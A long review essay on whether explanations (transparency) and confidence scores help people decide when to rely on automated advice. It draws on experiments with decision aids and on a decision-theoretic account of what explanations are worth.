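Suppose the doctor's aid makes most of its errors on bedside X-rays, where it mistakes the "portable" mark for a sign of pneumonia. If its confidence is also low on those films, a doctor who sees the box on the mark learns little more from the score, so the two are redundant. If its confidence is low on blurred films instead, the box and the score help her catch different errors, and their benefits add up. A low score could also prompt her to study a box that she would otherwise have skipped. Each would then make the other more useful, because she would use the score to decide when to check the box for what to look for.

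The third possibility is that people consult the explanation more when the score is low. Theories of how operators monitor machines predict this because they assume that people look where they expect to gain most. The same theories predict that people will consult the explanation less when the score is high, and so accept more of the mistakes that the aid makes with a high score.

An experiment with four displays can distinguish these possibilities. For example, people might have a d′ of 1.8 with neither kind of information, 2.0 with the score alone and 2.1 with the explanation alone. With both, d′ should then be about 2.1 if the two are redundant and about 2.3 if their benefits add up. A d′ well above 2.3 would suggest that each makes the other more useful.

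### The vehicle-selection task

Two of the main experiments use the same simulation, in which a participant sends one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area. The choice depends on arrival time, how easily the vehicle can be detected and fuel use, which are weighted differently on each mission. Weights of 80%, 10% and 10% make the choice easy, because one factor nearly decides it, while 45%, 45% and 10% make it hard. Conditions such as rain also change a vehicle's figures, but only if they lie on its path. A decision aid, the Recommender, uses all this information to list its preferred vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The participant then chooses between them.

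Suppose arrival time has a weight of 80%. Vehicle 1 would take 20 minutes and Vehicle 2 would take 24, but a storm on Vehicle 1's path adds 10 minutes. If the Recommender doesn't account for the storm, it will wrongly recommend Vehicle 1. The display determines how much of this mistake the participant can see.

- With low transparency, she sees only how heavily the Recommender weighted each quality, and has to work out the times from the map.
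- With medium transparency, she also sees the times the Recommender arrived at, 20 and 24 minutes, and has to realise that the 20 is wrong.
- With high transparency, a symbol marks every condition that the Recommender took into account, along with the minutes it added or subtracted. She can see that the storm is on the map but missing from the calculation.

If the storm added only two minutes, Vehicle 1 would still be faster and the advice would be right despite the mistake. Both experiments included harmless errors like this, so people couldn't safely reject the advice whenever they spotted one.

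The map shows everything needed to choose the right vehicle, so high transparency makes the advice easier to verify, as a highlighted path does in a maze. The researchers match high transparency to all three levels of the SAT model, but their Level 3 information covers the projected effects of rain and storms and includes no estimate of the chance that the advice is right.

### An aid with a good record and one with a poor record

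In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people complete 120 missions each with an automated aid called the Recommender. The aid was either 65% or 90% reliable, with either medium or high transparency. The researchers described the 65% version to participants as "only reasonably reliable" and the 90% version as "highly reliable", without giving figures. After every mission, participants learned whether the advice had been right. They therefore had a good idea of the aid's overall reliability, but no score showing how reliable each recommendation was.

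With medium transparency, people's hit rate was about one standard deviation lower with the less reliable aid than with the more reliable one, but with high transparency the difference was not significant. Averaged over both aids, the hit rate was 94% with high transparency and 88% with medium. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that high transparency removed the extra disuse of the less reliable aid. This makes sense, because someone who can check the current calculation has less need to judge the aid by its past mistakes.

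However, to score a hit in this experiment, participants had to accept correct advice and also judge correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Someone who chose the right vehicle but overlooked a harmless error did not score a hit. Some of the apparent disuse may therefore have been difficulty judging the information. The less reliable aid made more errors of every kind, but that can't fully explain the pattern, because the researchers also found it on 90 missions that were identical for both aids.

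The results for wrong advice are harder to interpret. With high transparency, people rejected 76% of the less reliable aid's wrong recommendations but only 65% of the more reliable aid's. Gegoff and colleagues describe this as misuse that transparency failed to prevent, and suspect that people with the more reliable aid studied the display less closely. But with medium transparency, reliability made no significant difference to how often people rejected wrong advice, so there was no extra misuse of the more reliable aid for high transparency to prevent. Perhaps high transparency helped people catch errors only when they expected the aid to be wrong.

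The evidence for either interpretation is weak. The difference between 76% and 65% was significant, but the interaction between reliability and transparency was not (p = 0.12). The more reliable aid gave each participant at most 12 wrong recommendations, and the researchers did not record where people looked.

People trusted the more reliable aid more (3.14 compared with 2.30 on a five-point scale), but transparency had no significant effect on trust. Trust should have risen with transparency if the extra detail had mainly made the Recommender look competent. People with high transparency made correct decisions faster (13.5 seconds compared with 18.0), which suggests that the display made checking easier.

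### Adding a confidence score

Gegoff and colleagues varied the aid's actual reliability, whereas Tatasciore and colleagues kept it at 75% and varied what people knew about it. Their 131 student participants completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. For 67 of the students, the Recommender also displayed a label on each mission, either "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that advice with these labels was right 90% and 60% of the time, respectively, which was accurate. Each label appeared on half of the missions.

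| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c | Seconds per correct decision | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 | 11.9 | 2.29 |
| High transparency | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 | 10.7 | 2.58 |
| Low transparency and confidence | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 | 11.4 | 2.52 |
| High transparency and confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 | 10.7 | 2.62 |

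Averaged over both groups, high transparency raised the hit rate from about 86% to 91% and d′ from 1.81 to 2.15, but people rejected wrong advice no more often. If transparency had only signalled reliability, they would have accepted more wrong advice too. Being able to follow the calculation apparently helped them confirm good advice.

People also leaned further towards agreeing with high transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that this could lead to over-reliance, but some lean is right when an aid is usually correct. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly and the aid is right with probability *p*, the most accurate threshold is

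c = −ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] / d′

With *p* at 0.75, this gives a best threshold of about −0.61 for low transparency and −0.51 for high. People's average thresholds were −0.25 and −0.39, so they leaned too little towards accepting the advice with either display, and high transparency brought them closer to the best threshold. The best threshold would lean less towards acceptance in a job where accepting bad advice did more damage than rejecting good advice.

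Calculated from these rates, participants' accuracy was about 82.5% with low transparency and 86.5% with high transparency. The aid alone was right on 75% of missions. On 20 practice missions without the aid, participants had averaged about 83% accuracy and 14 seconds per mission. So the aid made them faster with either display, but more accurate only with high transparency. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because participants did the practice missions first and may have improved since.

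Confidence information made no difference overall to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. But people who received it did use it.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 60% | 90% |
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 12.0 | 10.3 |

When the Recommender was highly confident, people decided faster and accepted more advice, both correct and wrong. Their ability to tell correct advice from wrong, measured by d′, did not change significantly. Confidence therefore changed how willing people were to agree, while transparency improved their ability to judge the advice.

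### What the confidence score could have done

In McGuirl and Sarter's flight simulator, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good rule for the pilots. It was not a good rule in the vehicle task, where such advice was right 60% of the time. The confidence score could help in that task only if people used it to decide what to check or weighed it against their own view.

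To combine the Recommender's confidence with her own evidence, a participant would multiply the odds that the advice is right by the strength of that evidence. Suppose that, before she considers the confidence, her reading of the map makes the advice three times as likely to be wrong as right. A confidence of 60% means odds of 3 to 2 that the advice is right, which her evidence reduces to 1 to 2, so she should reject it. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which her evidence reduces to 3 to 1, so she should accept it.

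Even perfect weighing would have helped little here. If a user with a d′ of 1.8 always chose the best threshold, confidence information would raise their accuracy only from about 85% to 87%, and their d′ by about 0.2. The two groups' average d′ differed by 0.01, with a margin of error of about ±0.3, so the experiment can't rule out that people got the full benefit of weighing.

When the Recommender was highly confident, participants could at least have saved time by accepting its advice without looking at the map. They thought for about ten seconds and were right on about 88% of these missions, but accepting the advice would have made them right on 90%. When the Recommender was somewhat confident, their effort was worthwhile, since they were right on about 82% of missions and the Recommender was right on 60%.

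The score didn't make transparency more useful either. High transparency raised d′ by 0.39 without confidence information and by 0.30 with it. The 95% interval for the difference between these benefits, calculated from the published test results, is roughly −0.37 to 0.19. A small increase in the benefit of transparency is therefore possible, but an increase as large as the benefit itself is unlikely.

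The results also do not show that transparency and confidence information were redundant. Hit rates rose with transparency by six points without confidence information and by four with it, a borderline interaction (p = 0.05) that weakly suggests redundancy. But confidence information had no clear benefit even on the low-transparency display, where it could have added a lot.

One reason may be that participants had time to check everything. They had 25 seconds for each mission and usually needed less than half of that, so they had little need for a score to help them choose which recommendations to check. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that in the experiments where graded alarms helped, people had a second task to do at the same time. A doctor with other patients waiting also has competing demands, and might gain more from a score than a student doing one mission at a time.

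### Describing the algorithm beforehand

The displays in the vehicle task explain each recommendation, but it is also possible to explain the aid once, before people start using it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tried this in a simulation where students steering a ship used an aid named Caskade to avoid colliding with another ship. The rules for avoiding collisions at sea generally favour turning right and passing behind the other ship, but a left turn is sometimes safer. In an earlier experiment, people often refused Caskade's advice to turn left.

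The new version of Caskade gave each possible turn three penalties between 0 and 1, for passing too close, straying off course and breaking the rule, and recommended the turn with the lower total. The instructions named the three factors but did not give the formula. A student advised to turn left could therefore infer that Caskade had taken the rule into account and that the other factors gave stronger reasons to break it.

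In the first experiment, 72 students received turning advice in 32 scenarios, and the advice was right in 28 (87.5%). They followed 82% of correct advice to turn right and 61% of correct advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues compare the 61% for left turns with 48% in the earlier experiment and credit the instructions for the improvement. But Caskade's algorithm had also changed, so the instructions were not the only difference. The baseline is uncertain too, because the paper elsewhere gives the earlier figure for left turns as 63%, which would mean no improvement.

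The second experiment tested whether confidence scores add anything to an explanation given in advance. All 56 students received the description of the algorithm, and half also saw a confidence score with each recommendation. This time the turning advice was right in 24 of 32 scenarios (75%).

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2, no scores | Experiment 2, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct turning advice accepted | 72% | 74.5% | 76.2% |
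| Wrong turning advice accepted | 68% | 51.3% | 60.6% |
| d′ calculated from these averages | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

The scores made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust, but the evidence that they had no effect is modest. For compliance with wrong advice, the data were only about twice as likely if the scores had no effect as if they had one.

The first experiment's d′ matters more than its compliance figures because it measures how well people distinguished correct advice from wrong advice. People who knew what Caskade considered accepted its wrong advice almost as often as its correct advice. Each person saw only four wrong recommendations, so the estimate is rough, but it gives no sign that the description helped them recognise errors. This is unsurprising, since people can know that an algorithm considers safety without knowing when it has misjudged which turn is safer.

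Caskade's accuracy also varied more than its scores did. Advice with a score of 75% to 80% was always right, while advice with a score of 65% to 69% was right in only 7 of 12 scenarios. A student who took the scores literally would have had little reason to treat the two differently. Caskade's scores were lowest when left and right turns were almost equally safe, which students could partly judge from the ships' courses. Averaged over both groups, students followed 81% of the advice on easy problems and 64% on hard ones. So the scores may have repeated information that was already on the screen.

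Tatasciore and colleagues' scores did not have this problem, because the researchers assigned them randomly to correct and wrong recommendations, in fixed proportions, regardless of how hard the mission was. The scores gave people information they couldn't have worked out from the map, but didn't indicate what might be wrong with a recommendation.

### Explanations that can and can't expose an error

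An explanation can direct a user to an error only if the error shows up in it. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) varied whether it did between two experiments, with 208 and 163 students. The students decided whether to close a school, which they were supposed to do if at least six inches of snow fell. The forecasts led to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time. Each student saw ten forecasts alone and ten with the underlying data on temperature, humidity, air pressure and the storm's path.

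In the first experiment, the data always matched the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. In the second, the data matched the actual snowfall, so a student who read them correctly could have caught the wrong forecasts.

| Effect of showing the data | Data matched the forecast | Data matched the actual snowfall |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in each forecast (scale of 1 to 6) | Rose by 0.39 | Rose by 0.62 |
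| How often students followed the forecast | No clear effect | Fell |
| Accuracy of decisions | Fell | No clear effect |
| Share who thought forecasts with data were more accurate | 55% | 63% |

The last row is good evidence of signalling. The forecasts with data were no more reliable than those without, but most students thought they were. Their higher trust did not make them follow the forecasts more, and they followed the forecasts less when they could use the data to spot errors. Even then, the students were no more accurate, so some of the forecasts they rejected must have been right. Several students said the data confused them.

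The data may not have caused the small drop in accuracy in the first experiment. The forecasts with and without data were for different imaginary snowfalls, and some may have been harder. Each set also contained only one to three wrong forecasts, too few to measure precisely how well students detected errors.

In the second experiment, the data raised students' final trust ratings mainly for the less reliable forecaster, which was right 70% of the time. As in Gegoff and colleagues' result for hits, transparency narrowed the gap between a good aid and a mediocre one. That is useful if people were rejecting the mediocre aid's good advice, but harmful if they come to trust that aid more than they should.

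### How far the two complement each other

Reasonable evidence suggests that reliability information and reasoning information have different effects. In the vehicle task, transparency improved d′ and confidence shifted the threshold, and each effect persisted when the other kind of information was present. An earlier experiment by Hussein and colleagues, with a simulated drone swarm, also supports this. According to *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, trust that came from the swarm's reliability increased reliance, while trust that came from transparency increased correct rejections. Short notes that Hussein and colleagues found no interaction between reliability and transparency on any outcome.

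None of these experiments found that people make better decisions with both confidence and transparency than with transparency alone, so this is still an assumption. Only the vehicle task compared all four combinations of the two. There is even less direct evidence that a low confidence score leads people to look at the explanation, since neither vehicle-task experiment tracked where people looked.

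*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) later tested a more direct prompt with the same task. Whenever participants' trust was inappropriate, the system told them to take their time and check the display carefully. Higher transparency again improved their use of advice, but the prompts neither improved it nor increased the benefit of transparency. This isn't a test of the same idea as a confidence score, because the prompts concerned the participant's trust rather than the chance of an error on a particular mission. Still, the result suggests that telling people to check carefully is not enough to make them notice more.

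Some people may be unable to use the extra detail even when a display directs them to it. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that transparency improved the use of advice among people who were better at controlling their attention, but not among those who were worse at it. People in the second group could still use a score without the explanation to decide when to hand a doubtful case to someone else.

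### Why the reviews of transparency disagree

Reviews of the wider research on transparency range from strongly favourable to inconclusive. The most favourable is *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023). Short reports their main results: transparency reduced errors by 0.99 standard deviations, raised trust by 0.81 and raised dependence on the automation by 0.45. Errors fell by 1.02 standard deviations in routine use but only 0.44 when the automation failed. The vehicle-task experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues found a similar imbalance, with a clear benefit when the advice was right and none when it was wrong.

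In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) reviewed 17 experiments and found a general trend in favour of transparency, especially when people responded to proposals or supervised an automated system. The results varied with the task, the type of system and how well the display integrated the extra information.

Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. One of her meta-analyses combined ten studies that compared displays with and without a single type of information. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she writes that the result did not justify concluding that transparency improves performance on average in studies like these. This is weaker than evidence of no effect. Many papers lacked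 the figures she needed, and she had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or whether journals had favoured positive results. In her own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts, and she again found no evidence that feature weights or decision rules helped.

The reviews differ partly because they define transparency differently. Pharmer and colleagues say that Sargent and colleagues' analysis counted raw data, instructions about the algorithm and confidence ratings as transparency. Averaging their effects can't show whether reasons or reliability information produced the benefit. Rajabiyazdi tried to compare more similar displays, which left her with far fewer studies and a less certain average.

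An average can also be positive when many individual systems gain nothing. In a meta-analysis that allows the true effect to vary between studies, the 95% range for the effect in a new system is approximately

*M* ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

where *M* is the average effect, SE is its standard error, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and *t* is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies. Suppose ten studies give an average benefit of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.15, and τ is 0.5. The average benefit is then very likely between 0.2 and 0.8, but the effect in the next system could be anywhere from −0.7 to 1.7. A designer who read only the average would be too confident that adding an explanation would help.

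More transparency can also do harm. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, cited by Tatasciore and colleagues and also on managing several uncrewed vehicles, it made people accept more wrong advice and lowered their sensitivity. So differences in the display and the users can reverse the result even within one kind of task.

Experiments with professional operators have also had mixed results. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, displays showed what local automation was doing, such as individual controllers and safety interlocks, and the crews performed better. In the third, the automation carried out whole operating procedures and had its own displays showing what it was doing, but the benefit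 did not appear. A crew can compare what a controller is doing with the state of the equipment it controls, but to judge a whole procedure they must keep track of many steps and the reasons for them. This is closer to the position of a doctor whose AI aid recommends a course of treatment.

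## How much an explanation adds to a prediction and a confidence score

The aid computes everything it displays (the diagnosis, the confidence score and the coloured box) from the same X-ray the emergency doctor has in front of her. If she could get everything relevant to the diagnosis from the X-ray herself, she wouldn't need the display. An explanation can help her only because she can't, and how much it helps depends on what she misses and on what she has already learned from the diagnosis and score.

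Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, precisely define the value of an explanation as how much it improves decisions, rather than how faithful it is or how well users think they understand it.

### Putting a number on information

Guo and colleagues define a decision by its possible actions, the possible states of the world, a prior probability for each state, and a utility (a score) for each action in each state. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to biopsy a patient. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Doing nothing scores 0.5 in either case, because without a biopsy the doctor never finds out whether the patient has the disease. She should therefore biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 50%.

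A signal is anything she sees before choosing, such as the film or the aid's recommendation. The best average score that anyone could achieve with a set of signals *V* is

R(*V*) = Σᵥ P(*v*) × maxₐ Σₛ P(*s* | *v*) *u*(*a*, *s*)

For each possible set of signals *v*, an ideal reasoner works out the probability of each state *s* and takes the action *a* with the highest expected score. Her average score over all cases is R(*V*). She must know exactly how often each set of signals occurs with each state. Without signals, she must treat every patient alike, and her average score is the baseline R(∅). The value of the signals is R(*V*) − R(∅).

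Suppose the films of 100 patients fall into three groups.

| What the film shows | Patients | Patients with the disease | Does the aid recommend a biopsy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pale patch | 30 | 27 | Yes |
| A "portable" mark but no patch | 20 | 6 | Yes |
| Neither | 50 | 5 | No |

With no signals, the best policy is to biopsy nobody, which scores 0.50. A reasoner who sees only the aid's recommendations should follow them. Of the 50 patients the aid picks out, 33 have the disease, so the average score over all 100 patients is 0.58. A confidence score of 66% on each of these recommendations would be perfectly calibrated but add nothing. A box that shows whether the aid reacted to a patch or a mark raises the average to 0.62, because the reasoner can skip the biopsy for the 20 patients with marks.

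But a better confidence score would make the box unnecessary. If the aid gave a 90% chance of disease for films with patches and 30% for films with marks, the score alone would be worth 0.62. So how much an explanation adds depends on how good the confidence score is. An ideal reasoner who sees the film also gets 0.62 without any help.

Guo and colleagues define three values, which this example can illustrate.

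- The theoretical value is R(*X*) − R(∅), where *X* is the whole input (the film). Here it is 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12. It is the same for every explanation, because it measures only how much there is to find in the input.
- The human-complementary value is R(*X*) − R(*A*), where *A* stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. Suppose doctors who see the film and the recommendation biopsy 20 of the 30 patients with patches, 18 of whom have the disease, and nobody else. Their decisions are worth 0.58, so at most 0.04 is left to gain.
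- The behavioural value is the change in people's actual average score when an experimenter adds the explanation. If the box took these doctors from 0.58 to 0.60, it would be 0.02, half of what was left.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Guo and colleagues prove, as their main theoretical result (Proposition 1), that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has both. The proof has four steps, in which *x* is the input, *ŷ* is the prediction, *z* is the explanation and *s* is the true state.

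1. The software computes *z* from *x* and *ŷ*. Given those two, only one explanation is possible, and it is the same whether or not the patient has the disease. So P(*z* | *x*, *ŷ*, *s*) = 1.
2. The probability of seeing all three signals in a given state is P(*x*, *ŷ*, *z* | *s*) = P(*z* | *x*, *ŷ*, *s*) × P(*x*, *ŷ* | *s*), which is just P(*x*, *ŷ* | *s*).
3. Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with the prior. Since neither has changed, P(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = P(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*).
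4. With the same beliefs, the reasoner chooses the same action and expects the same score. This holds in every case, so the average score is the same too.

Guo and colleagues prove this slightly differently, using a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. The theorem implies that processing a signal can't make it more valuable for any decision.

If this reasoner sees everything the model used, the prediction doesn't help her either, so the same limit applies to predictions and explanations. In a maze, she would see the way out at once and need neither the answer nor a highlighted path, although highlighted paths helped real people a great deal. The proposition implies that an explanation adds no new evidence about the case, so it can help only people who can't extract everything from the input themselves.

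The result doesn't cover every explanation. If the aid had quoted the patient's old records, the quotation could add information even for an ideal reasoner who had only the film. A box could also add information for someone who can't see the film, as in the example.

The same result should apply to a confidence score. Guo and colleagues don't discuss this case separately, but by the same four steps, a score computed from the input adds nothing to it. An overall accuracy figure doesn't help the ideal reasoner either, because she already knows how often each signal goes with each outcome. For example, she knows how often the aid is right when it shows 88%, and that only 30% of patients have the disease when the box is on the mark.

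Real users don't know exactly how inputs and predictions relate to the truth, but they can learn some of this from reliability information. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues consider several ways in which people fall short of the ideal. Some people may not see the input clearly, and an explanation helps them if it is easier to read than the input. Others may have the right beliefs but choose carelessly, and an explanation may help them judge how much weight to give the prediction. But a person who has no idea how the inputs or the predictions relate to the truth has no grounds for judging an explanation. To help that person, the explanation would have to include something like the probability that the prediction is correct, which a confidence score already provides.

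The box in the example adds 0.04 only if the doctor knows what a mark means. She needs to know less to use a calibrated score, because it gives the probability directly.

The box example supports Guo and colleagues, who reject Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only by letting people verify the answer. A doctor who sees the box on the mark can skip the biopsy without having verified anything about the patient.

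Other papers have used the same approach. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures what advice would be worth if people used it perfectly, and notes that they may misread it or give it too much or too little weight. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a version of SHAP that values information by how much it reveals about the true outcome, not just about the AI's prediction.

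### How much there was to gain

Guo and colleagues calculated these values for a heart problem, using real chest X-rays and hospital records. They identified the problem from blood tests. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. They then produced four kinds of explanation: LIME, SHAP, the most similar case with the same prediction, and the most similar case with a different one. The similar cases were more informative on their own than LIME or SHAP, but all four kinds were much less informative than the input.

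The "human decisions" in this example came from a rule that the researchers applied to radiologists' written reports, not from doctors. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that these decisions were worth hardly more than treating every patient alike. Real doctors would presumably do better, since the radiologists weren't deciding on a biopsy when they wrote their reports. The example shows how to do the calculation but provides little evidence of what explanations are worth to doctors.

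The numbers also depend on how the researchers estimate R. Every X-ray is unique, so a reasoner who had memorised the data would seem to make perfect decisions. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar X-rays and test the groups on cases they had held back. The estimate leaves out any information lost in the grouping, even if a skilled person could use it.

They also reanalysed two experiments with real participants. One was a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The other was the review-classification experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which everyone with AI help saw a confidence score.

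| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Highlighted words | 10 (7 to 13) |
| | Similar reviews | 8 (4 to 11) |
| | Randomly highlighted words | 7 (3 to 10) |
| Classifying book reviews | Highlights for the AI's answer | 1 (0 to 2) |
| | Highlights for both answers | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| | Highlights by experts | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| Classifying beer reviews | Highlights for the AI's answer | −1 (−2 to 0) |
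| | Highlights for both answers | −2 (−3 to −1) |
| | Highlights by experts | 0 (−1 to 1) |

Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to how much room people had to improve. Without explanations, people judging the hotel reviews captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, and the similar reviews and the real highlights contained information that their decisions didn't reflect. On the book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost no information that wasn't already reflected in people's decisions. They say that their analysis would have predicted the poor results if run before the experiment.

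That may be right, but it doesn't explain the effect of the random highlights as well. They marked words regardless of what mattered in the review, yet they raised accuracy by seven points, which is not clearly less than the real highlights did. According to *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), the AI in the hotel-review task was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%, and explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers whether they were right or wrong. With a gap that large, anything that makes people agree with the AI more will make them more accurate. Some of the benefit of the real highlights probably came from this too, though highlights of any kind might also make people read more carefully. The behavioural value doesn't distinguish between these causes, because it measures only the final score.

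### A score or a bar chart

Zhang and colleagues directly compared confidence scores with explanations. In their first experiment, 72 participants predicted whether Americans in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000. For each person, participants saw eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and how often people with each attribute earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they judged 40 more, each time giving their own answer and then choosing between it and the AI's. Half of the participants also saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people.

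Showing participants the AI's confidence scores led them to choose its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without the scores, they chose it about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores had this effect even on participants who had to decide whether to use the AI's answer before seeing it.

But the scores didn't make anyone significantly more accurate. People were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75%. The AI also did better than people at every level of confidence, because the cases that were hard for it were hard for them too. A typical participant would have done best to take the AI's answer every time, so the score couldn't help them choose between its answer and their own.

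Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by training a version of the AI without marital status, the most important fact, and telling these participants that they knew something the AI didn't. This made no significant difference, perhaps because this version was nearly as accurate as the full one (83% compared with 84% on ordinary cases).

In the second experiment, nine new participants saw a bar chart instead of a confidence score. Each bar showed how far one fact had pushed the prediction up or down, calculated with the same method as SHAP. Zhang and colleagues compared these participants with people from the first experiment who had seen the AI's answer with or without a score. People with the chart chose the AI's answer about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high, much like people without scores, and they chose it less often overall than people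 with scores. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three groups.

The groups were tiny, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The result for choices is still interesting, because the chart should have been at least as informative as the score. The bars add up to the model's output, so the AI is unsure when the upward and downward bars nearly cancel out. Participants could in principle have worked out the confidence from the chart, but apparently they didn't. Nobody saw both the chart and the score, so the experiment didn't test whether the chart adds anything to the score.

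Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined 146 participants from their loan study with 96 from a study of job applications. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and one of two kinds of explanation. One kind showed how much each fact about the applicant affected the prediction, and the other gave rules or a more general description of the model. The accuracy rates below are for cases where the AI was right, and are calculated from the paper's statistical model.

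| Explanation | AI's confidence low | AI's confidence high |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or general description | 49% | 73% |
| Contribution of each fact | 59% | 81% |

The contributions helped by a similar amount at both levels of confidence, so there is no sign that a high or low score made them more useful. But in these cases a correct decision is one that agrees with the AI, so the contributions may just have been more persuasive. The difference between the columns doesn't show the effect of displaying a score, because everyone saw one and the high-confidence cases may have been easier. The study also had no group without an explanation, so it can compare the two explanations but can't measure what either adds.

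For wrong advice, Cau and Spano analysed only the 133 decisions in which the AI was also unsure. Seeing the contributions seemed to make people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking less likely to copy the wrong answer, and people who do enjoy it more likely to. This evidence is shaky because the pattern was only just significant (p = 0.041) and the published figures are inconsistent. The reported rates of copying the wrong answer are between 11% and 28%, but the published model implies rates between about 60% and 80% for hiring decisions.

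### Explaining bad advice

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues also used a hiring task. They asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from 0% to 100% suitable. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a rating from an algorithm. Three of the algorithm's ratings were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five qualifications had affected each of the algorithm's ratings.

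The researchers designed the charts to expose the errors. One chart showed an applicant's final grade counting heavily against them, although the CV listed the grade as above average. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could see that something was wrong.

People noticed that the low ratings were inaccurate. They moved an average of 27 points away from them, compared with 15 points from the accurate ones. The explanatory charts should have helped people reject the inaccurate ratings, but people who saw the charts stayed closer to those ratings than people who didn't. The charts made no significant difference when the ratings were accurate.

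This looks like signalling, although participants with charts didn't rate the algorithm as more competent or say they trusted it more. They did feel they understood it better (3.0 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). Perhaps the charts made each rating seem justified without changing participants' opinion of the algorithm, as the highlighted words may have done in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The researchers had expected the opposite result and found this one in an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. They tested only ratings that were much too low and gave participants no confidence scores.

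*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent of these experiments. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI assessed each car's photographs and specifications and gave them advice, which was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice. Others saw the advice with a written explanation, with the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, or with both. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

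| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% | 0.30 | −0.31 |
| With separate assessments | 72% | 64% | 63.1% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| With explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| With both | 77% | 64% | 66.9% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

Mishra and colleagues call the share of right decisions "appropriate reliance". It rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but the rise doesn't show that people had learned when to rely on the AI. They accepted more wrong advice as well as more correct advice, and the differences in d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, are well within what chance could produce. If d′ had stayed at 0.30 and people had only become more willing to agree, the share would still have reached about 65.6%. Accepting all the advice would have made them right 75% of the time.

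When the separate assessments agreed with each other, seeing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 71% to 80% but cut rejection of wrong advice from 38% to 25%. Seeing them changed almost nothing when they disagreed. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct, because the researchers had chosen cars for which the AI was right equally often whether the assessments agreed or disagreed.

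Participants had no way of knowing that. Their inference would have been reasonable if the two assessments had been independent, but both came from the same language model, which could easily make the same mistake twice. To interpret the agreement, participants needed to know how often the AI was right when its assessments agreed, which the display didn't show.

### The average across experiments

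The largest summary of this research is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Guo and colleagues describe it as covering 370 studies, but many experiments contributed several effect sizes.

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to these results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both.

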